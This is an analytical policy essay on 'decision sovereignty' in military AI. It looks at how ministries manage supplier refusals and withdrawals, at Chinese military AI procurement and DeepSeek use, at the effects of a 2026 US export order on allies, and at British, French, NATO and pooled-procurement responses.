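A ministry could have three suppliers and good contracts and still let a model's refusals determine which options officers see. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* proposes a way to keep such decisions with the state. It defines decision sovereignty as control over which AI outputs may inform which actions, which model does each task, which version runs, what limits apply, what the system records, and who approves the final action.

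The proposed system has six layers:

1. An input layer records where the data came from and how reliable they are.
2. One or more models analyse the data and produce summaries, warnings or options.
3. State-controlled software chooses the model for each task, converts the answers into a common format and switches to another model if one becomes unavailable.
4. State-owned rules check the answers and send doubtful cases to human reviewers.
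5. An authorised person or institution decides whether to act.
6. A log records the model, version, prompt and human decisions, so that officials can investigate mistakes or return to an earlier version.

The supplier provides only the model in the second layer. Suppose an army uses two models to look for missile launchers in satellite images. Under its own rules, a location might go on a target list only if both models have found it and an officer has examined the image. If one supplier withdrew, the army could send the images to another model or require a second officer to check them, without changing the rule about who approves a target.

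*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* is a conceptual paper and does not test the design. Its two authors present a public version of their own proprietary framework but keep the internal methods secret. They suggest that later research could measure how well a system copes with a change of supplier. They also propose that buyers ask, before signing, whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification.

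A test might reveal some limits of the design. If a model refuses a task, the ministry would still need another model that accepts it, because state-owned rules can reject an answer but cannot force a model to give one. Converting every answer into a common format could also discard details that only one model provides.

The ministry also needs someone to build and maintain the software that connects the models. If a contractor such as Palantir owns that software, the ministry may become less dependent on AI developers but more dependent on Palantir. To avoid this, it would need to control the rules and interfaces itself, as the Air Force says it does for the F-47.

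## How China and US allies secure military AI

The Pentagon is a minor customer of the frontier developers, but most of them are American, so the US government can regulate them and block their exports. The Chinese state has even more power over its companies. The armed forces of Britain, France and other US allies have to buy the best models from companies subject to a foreign government.

### Military-civil fusion

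Military-civil fusion is China's policy of connecting the defence industry to the civilian economy so that the armed forces can draw on civilian technology. It grew out of a policy from 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it a central part of his defence policy, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The government wants civilian technology to reach the military faster. It also wants private firms to compete with the state-owned arms makers, and has reformed procurement since 2013 to let more of them bid. Officials now use the term less often in public, but their goals seem unchanged.

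In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article published by the US Army War College, Ruzic (2026) argues that China's system adopts military AI better than the West's. He writes that China moves commercial AI into military use through established channels, sets technical standards centrally and funds AI as a strategic priority in peacetime, while Western governments react to threats and then spend years on compliance. However, he acknowledges inferring much of his account of China from outward signs, such as exercises and official papers, because outsiders cannot see how its institutions work.

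### Who wins Chinese military AI contracts

Procurement records are more direct evidence. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the Chinese military published between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, used the models to extract each contract's value, winner and bidders, and checked a sample by hand. They defined AI broadly to include drones, logistics systems and virtual reality as well as language models.

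The table covers the 338 organisations that won two or more contracts, out of 1,560 that won at least one. The contract count for state-owned companies is an estimate based on their average contract value and the share of notices that included a price.

| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
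| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

Companies that report no state ownership won almost half of these contracts but only about a quarter of the disclosed value. Most of these companies are small, and two-thirds were founded after 2010. The largest winners were established defence companies, such as China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military electronics, which won 90 contracts. Among the newer companies, iFlytek Digital won the most contracts, with 20, including one for speech processing and translation.

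All three types of supplier won between 61% and 63% of the contracts they were recorded as bidding for. This suggests more competition than the Chinese defence industry is known for. However, the real success rates were probably lower, because each notice lists only the three best bids.

The distinction between private and state-owned companies is also unclear. Sichuan Tengden was one of the first companies outside state ownership known to have sold the military a complete combat drone, the TB-001. Its founder had helped design fighters at a state aircraft institute, and two regional governments had invested in the company. McFaul and colleagues expect that many of the other newer companies have informal ties to the state.

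The 2,090 notices that gave a price total only $535.5 million over two years, less than three days' worth of the payments Anthropic has committed to make in a year. This total excludes secret contracts, which may be much larger. Companies that do well on public contracts can also gain access to non-public ones, which helps explain why thousands of organisations bid for such modest amounts. But nothing in the published contracts suggests that the military is paying to develop China's leading general-purpose models.

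China's military does know which tools it wants. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of the military's requests to suppliers from the same two years. These include software to support commanders' decisions, improve sensors and combine data from different sources, among many other things. Like the AI in a drone, these tools have specific jobs that an army can describe and test, so it can direct their development without any influence over the underlying model.

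### DeepSeek in the Chinese military

Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* identified dozens of military procurement documents from a six-month period in 2025 that asked for tools based on DeepSeek's open-weight models. These are a tiny share of the notices on the military's procurement platform, which posts roughly 25,000 every day. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which builds computers mainly around processors from the Chinese company Huawei.

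Chinese military researchers like DeepSeek's models because they need relatively little computing power and can run on domestic chips. One paper from the National University of Defense Technology put their training energy at about 40% less than that of models like GPT-4. That comparison was already dated, since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. A senior aircraft designer who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek for research.

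Others in the military have doubts. Experts at its artillery and air defence academy wrote that the R1 model was too large for small autonomous vehicles and that the version better suited to them sometimes recommended overly aggressive targets. Other researchers worried about leaks, tampering and tests with too few samples to prove much.

These contracts are evidence of spin-on. DeepSeek had already published its models for anyone to download, and other companies turned them into military tools. The armed forces did not need to influence DeepSeek to get the models, which a Western army could also have downloaded. DeepSeek's founder met Xi in February 2025, and the government may have influenced the company in private, but the procurement documents do not show that the military chose which abilities the company developed.

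The evidence of state direction is stronger for chips. Reuters (2025) described a public campaign by Beijing to make companies use Chinese technology. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, who had analysed several hundred military tenders, told Reuters that the armed forces were increasingly using contractors that claim to rely only on Chinese hardware. Reuters could not confirm the trend, but its own review of tenders and patents found demand for Huawei's chips. This policy protects the military from US export controls but means using less advanced chips.

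### Does more power over companies give more influence?

In the bargaining condition, the Chinese state can make P, the expected penalty for refusing, very large. Anthropic persuaded a judge to block most of the penalties against it, but a Chinese developer could hardly count on a court to do the same. It is hard to imagine a Chinese developer publicly refusing the armed forces for months and continuing to grow.

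This power probably gives the Chinese military secure access and whatever terms of use it wants. The power would matter most if a developer stopped publishing its best models, as DeepSeek's new approval policy would allow. Foreign armies would then lose access to the next version, but China's could probably still get it.

Officials can have power over companies without knowing which research will succeed. China's best open models were still several months behind the best closed American ones in 2026. This gap is an imperfect test of state direction, because US export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy, and with equal access they might have caught up. But there is no public evidence that military direction, rather than commercial competition, has produced China's best models.

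### The double weakness of US allies

When a US ally buys an American model, its defence ministry is an even smaller customer than the Pentagon, so M, the supplier's profit from the contract, is tiny. The ministry is also a foreign customer, so the US government can stop the sale even if both sides want it. No contract term fully removes this risk, because the developer has to obey American law whatever it has promised abroad.

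The export order of 12 June 2026 applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains, and made no general exception for allies. According to a member of the House of Lords, the upper house of the British parliament, Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply.

### What the export order did abroad

British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5, according to Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026). Far fewer organisations lost Mythos 5, because Anthropic had made it available to only about 50, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. Foreign users also had to wait for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI kept its limited first release within the United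 States, according to AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026).

The reported losses were mainly civilian, and customers could go back to older models, but the political reaction was much stronger than the practical damage. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a step towards making such cut-offs normal. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the question was one of national defence, because armed forces increasingly use the most capable models in drones and cyber security.

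Three days after the order, G7 leaders meeting in France discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give approved countries or companies access to advanced American models, according to Stargardter in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. President Emmanuel Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment. In public he called the order "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed (Newsday, 2026). The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for close coordination with Washington but said Europe also had to catch up (The National, 2026).

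Macron's argument was about L, the sales American developers would lose elsewhere. These potential losses give developers a good reason to oppose export restrictions, but the US government makes the decision and may accept some of them for the sake of security.

It is unclear whether the allies' complaints helped persuade the Commerce Department to lift the controls on 30 June, because Anthropic and American customers also wanted the models back. The department can restore the controls whenever it chooses, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Anthropic went ahead with plans to give 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to Mythos. The European Commission was still negotiating for access in early July and was using an OpenAI cyber security model meanwhile. When NATO leaders met in Ankara that month, Washington was still deciding which allies could use the models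 with the strongest cyber abilities, Stanciuc reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026).

### Britain, France and NATO

Allies have responded to this dependence in different ways. Britain buys from American companies, including Palantir and Google, while trying to make the models replaceable. France has an AI agency inside its defence ministry and an agreement with Mistral, the country's leading developer. NATO has bought Palantir's Maven system, which the US military already uses.

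| | What the approach secures | What the buyer still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: American suppliers and British connecting software | The best available models, and an easier change of supplier | US permission for the best models |
| France: a domestic developer and a military AI agency | A model that Washington cannot directly withdraw | Mistral keeping up, and foreign chips |
| NATO: a shared American system | A common system for many allies | Palantir, US law and the models inside the system |

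On 2 December 2026, the British government announced a £3.1 million contract with Arondite, a British defence start-up, to let the armed forces swap AI models from many suppliers without replacing the underlying systems (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026). The Royal Navy and two other parts of the forces already use Arondite's platform. Another company, Doubleword, received £2 million to give the government access to open-weight models on British computers for 18 months.

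These contracts are the first from a £180 million programme that makes the government an early customer of young AI companies. The companies keep the intellectual property they create. That should help them attract investors and sell elsewhere, but it may leave the defence ministry dependent on Arondite for the software that frees it from dependence on other suppliers. But Arondite is under British jurisdiction, so the government could use its sovereign powers if the company refused to cooperate.

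The amounts are tiny for a country that plans to spend £298 billion on its armed forces over four years. They suit connecting and running models, which costs far less than training them. Ministers have also put £500 million into a fund for British AI companies and £1.1 billion into a plan for AI hardware, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the record of a House of Lords debate. Up to £400 million of the hardware money is for buying new types of chip. The minister said that Britain wanted "technologies that no one else can do without". It could then bargain with other countries without owning a frontier model. The Dutch company ASML has this kind of position because it alone makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips. But ASML took decades to reach that position, and a country that withheld such a product from the United States would also hurt its own exporters.

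Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to Britain's national AI institute, said in the same debate that Britain could train its own model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". The Swiss model Apertus suggests that budget is realistic for a competent model, but not for a frontier one.

Britain also has influence that does not come from procurement. Its AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release, because developers value its expertise. This gave officials early warning of the risks, but no say over the export order. A peer complained that Anthropic had released Fable 5 even though the institute had found ways around the models' safeguards.

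France has accepted a different trade-off. Mistral's models are weaker than the leading American ones, but France may have more influence over them because the company is small enough for a government to be a major investor or customer. Nolan reports that in June 2026 Mistral was in talks to raise $3.5 billion at a valuation of $23.2 billion. A 10% stake at that valuation would cost about $2.3 billion, compared with about $140 billion for a similar stake in Anthropic. A large military order could also affect what Mistral works on next, especially if the company needed the money.

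A military AI agency gives a ministry its own engineers, who can adapt a model and judge what suppliers offer. The ministry will still need someone else's model for general-purpose work unless it can train its own.

NATO's choice of Maven makes it easier for allied headquarters to work with American ones, but it also gives them a common point of failure. The allies have some political protection against being cut off, because American officers hold senior posts in NATO's command structure, including the top military post in Europe, so losing the system would harm the United States too. A European country that buys a system for its own use does not have that protection.

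Tucker (2026) reports that NATO has since gained access to OpenAI's most advanced cybersecurity AI. With the company's help, NATO staff built and used AI agents in a November 2026 exercise. An alliance can evidently get access that some of its members had struggled to get that summer. But if the US government objected to a later version, OpenAI would probably have to withhold it.

### Could defence spending help smaller countries catch up?

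In April 2026, before the export order, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House argued that rising military budgets could make the AI industry less concentrated in the United States and China (Bego 2026, *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*). EU countries spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly double the figure a decade earlier. If more of that money went to local AI companies, they could grow without moving abroad for capital. Engineers would gather in the same cities, investors would follow, and some military products would also sell to civilian buyers. Bego notes that Silicon Valley grew partly on defence contracts.

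She also argues that experience of war can partly make up for a lack of money. Ukraine lets companies test drones and software in combat and change them quickly. Israel, where many technology workers have served in the armed forces, ranks seventh in one index of AI industries but has only the 29th largest economy. South Korea built a successful arms export industry by bringing its large companies into military production.

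The argument is most convincing for military applications. The US Air Force's open competitions helped young companies win venture capital and later contracts, and European governments could copy them. Ukraine also controls data from a large modern war, which developers cannot easily get elsewhere. Ruzic describes how Ukraine's Brave1 programme moves civilian technology into combat within weeks, though he doubts that a country at peace could reproduce the conditions that make this possible.

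None of these examples produced a frontier model. Bego separates the race to build the most advanced AI from the races to spread it through the economy and to find uses for it, and thinks smaller countries have a better chance in the last two. She also thinks that if AI companies lost value, attention could shift to cheaper open models. By late 2026 there was little sign of that at Anthropic, whose revenue was still growing fast.

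Cost is the most obvious obstacle. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a package for chips, data centres, cloud computing, AI and open-source software worth an estimated €422 billion ($490 billion) over ten years. That is about $49 billion a year, or 7% of what the largest American cloud companies planned to spend on AI data centres in 2026. The Commission has not decided how to pay for it. Nolan reports that only about a tenth of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble".

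Europe's defence technology companies also started from a low base. By some estimates, venture capital for military and dual-use AI in the EU rose by around 80% between 2024 and 2025, but American defence technology still attracts about three times as much investment as defence technology in all the European NATO countries combined. Bego adds that large, later-stage investments remain hard to find in Europe.

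Chips are a harder problem than money. The United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI figures that Nolan cites. A European data centre would still mostly run on American-designed chips, so much of the new spending would go to Nvidia. Washington could not easily disable chips already installed, but it could withhold the next generation. China's answer is to use Huawei's chips, but US allies would be reluctant to buy them for military use.

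Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, questions whether Europe should join the race and suggests smaller models that need less electricity and fewer data centres. A model slightly behind the frontier may be good enough for summarising documents or recognising vehicles. But it would be a poor substitute for Mythos in cyber defence, where an attacker with a better model may find a weakness first.

### Could allies pool their demand?

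Countries that cannot afford to develop a fighter jet alone sometimes do it together, as Britain, Italy and Japan are doing in the Global Combat Air Programme. After the export order, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed a similar approach for AI, in which the EU would share computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain through a consortium. Britain and Germany also signed a cooperation agreement that month, according to the French Treasury's news on data and AI (DG Trésor, 2026).

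US allies would gain little by buying American models together. If ten defence ministries each spent $50 million a year with Anthropic, their combined $500 million would be about 0.7% of the company's annualised revenue in late 2026. They might get a better price or a longer notice period, but one Commerce Department order could still cut off all ten.

The same $500 million a year would mean far more to a developer like Mistral or Canada's Cohere. It might pay for a version of the developer's model that handled several European languages, ran on military computers and came with a copy of the weights for each ministry. The allies would have to accept a weaker general-purpose model.

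Developing their own frontier model would cost much more. Anthropic's commitments for a single year equal about 16% of what EU countries spent on defence in 2025. A consortium would need less because it would not have to serve millions of commercial customers, but it would also lack the revenue from them. Governments could afford such a project if they considered it as urgent as rearmament, but they would still have to find the researchers and the chips.

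They would also have to agree on who controls the model, and a fighter programme is only partly a guide.

| Question | Shared fighter | Shared AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | A joint company can hold the design | The partners could own the weights jointly, with a right to keep them after leaving |
| Who hosts it? | Each air force keeps its own aircraft | Each ministry could run a full copy, because copying the weights costs almost nothing |
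| Who updates it? | One design authority, over several decades | A joint team that would have to release new versions every few months |
| How do partners share the work? | Factories in each country make different parts | Less easily, because training works best with the chips close together |

Partners can share the hosting of an AI model more easily than that of a fighter jet. If every partner holds a complete copy of the model, none can switch off another's, but a thief needs to break into only one partner's systems to steal it.

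Updates would cause more trouble, because a consortium that took a year to agree on its next AI model would fall further behind the frontier than the best open-weight models already are. A fighter programme can still deliver a useful aircraft after its partners argue for a year about a requirement. The AI consortium would probably need a small team that could make decisions without a vote of every government, and governments are often reluctant to give up that much control over military projects.

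Secret data and national rules are less of an obstacle. The consortium could train a common model without classified material, and each ministry could then post-train it on its own computers without showing its intelligence reports to the others. One country could let its version help choose targets while another prohibited this.

Lagodinsky's proposal to share computing avoids much of this negotiation. Partners could divide chip time according to what each had paid, and each could run the models it preferred. They could also share the cost of testing those models on military tasks. But they would still depend on American companies for new chips and on a commercial developer for the next model.
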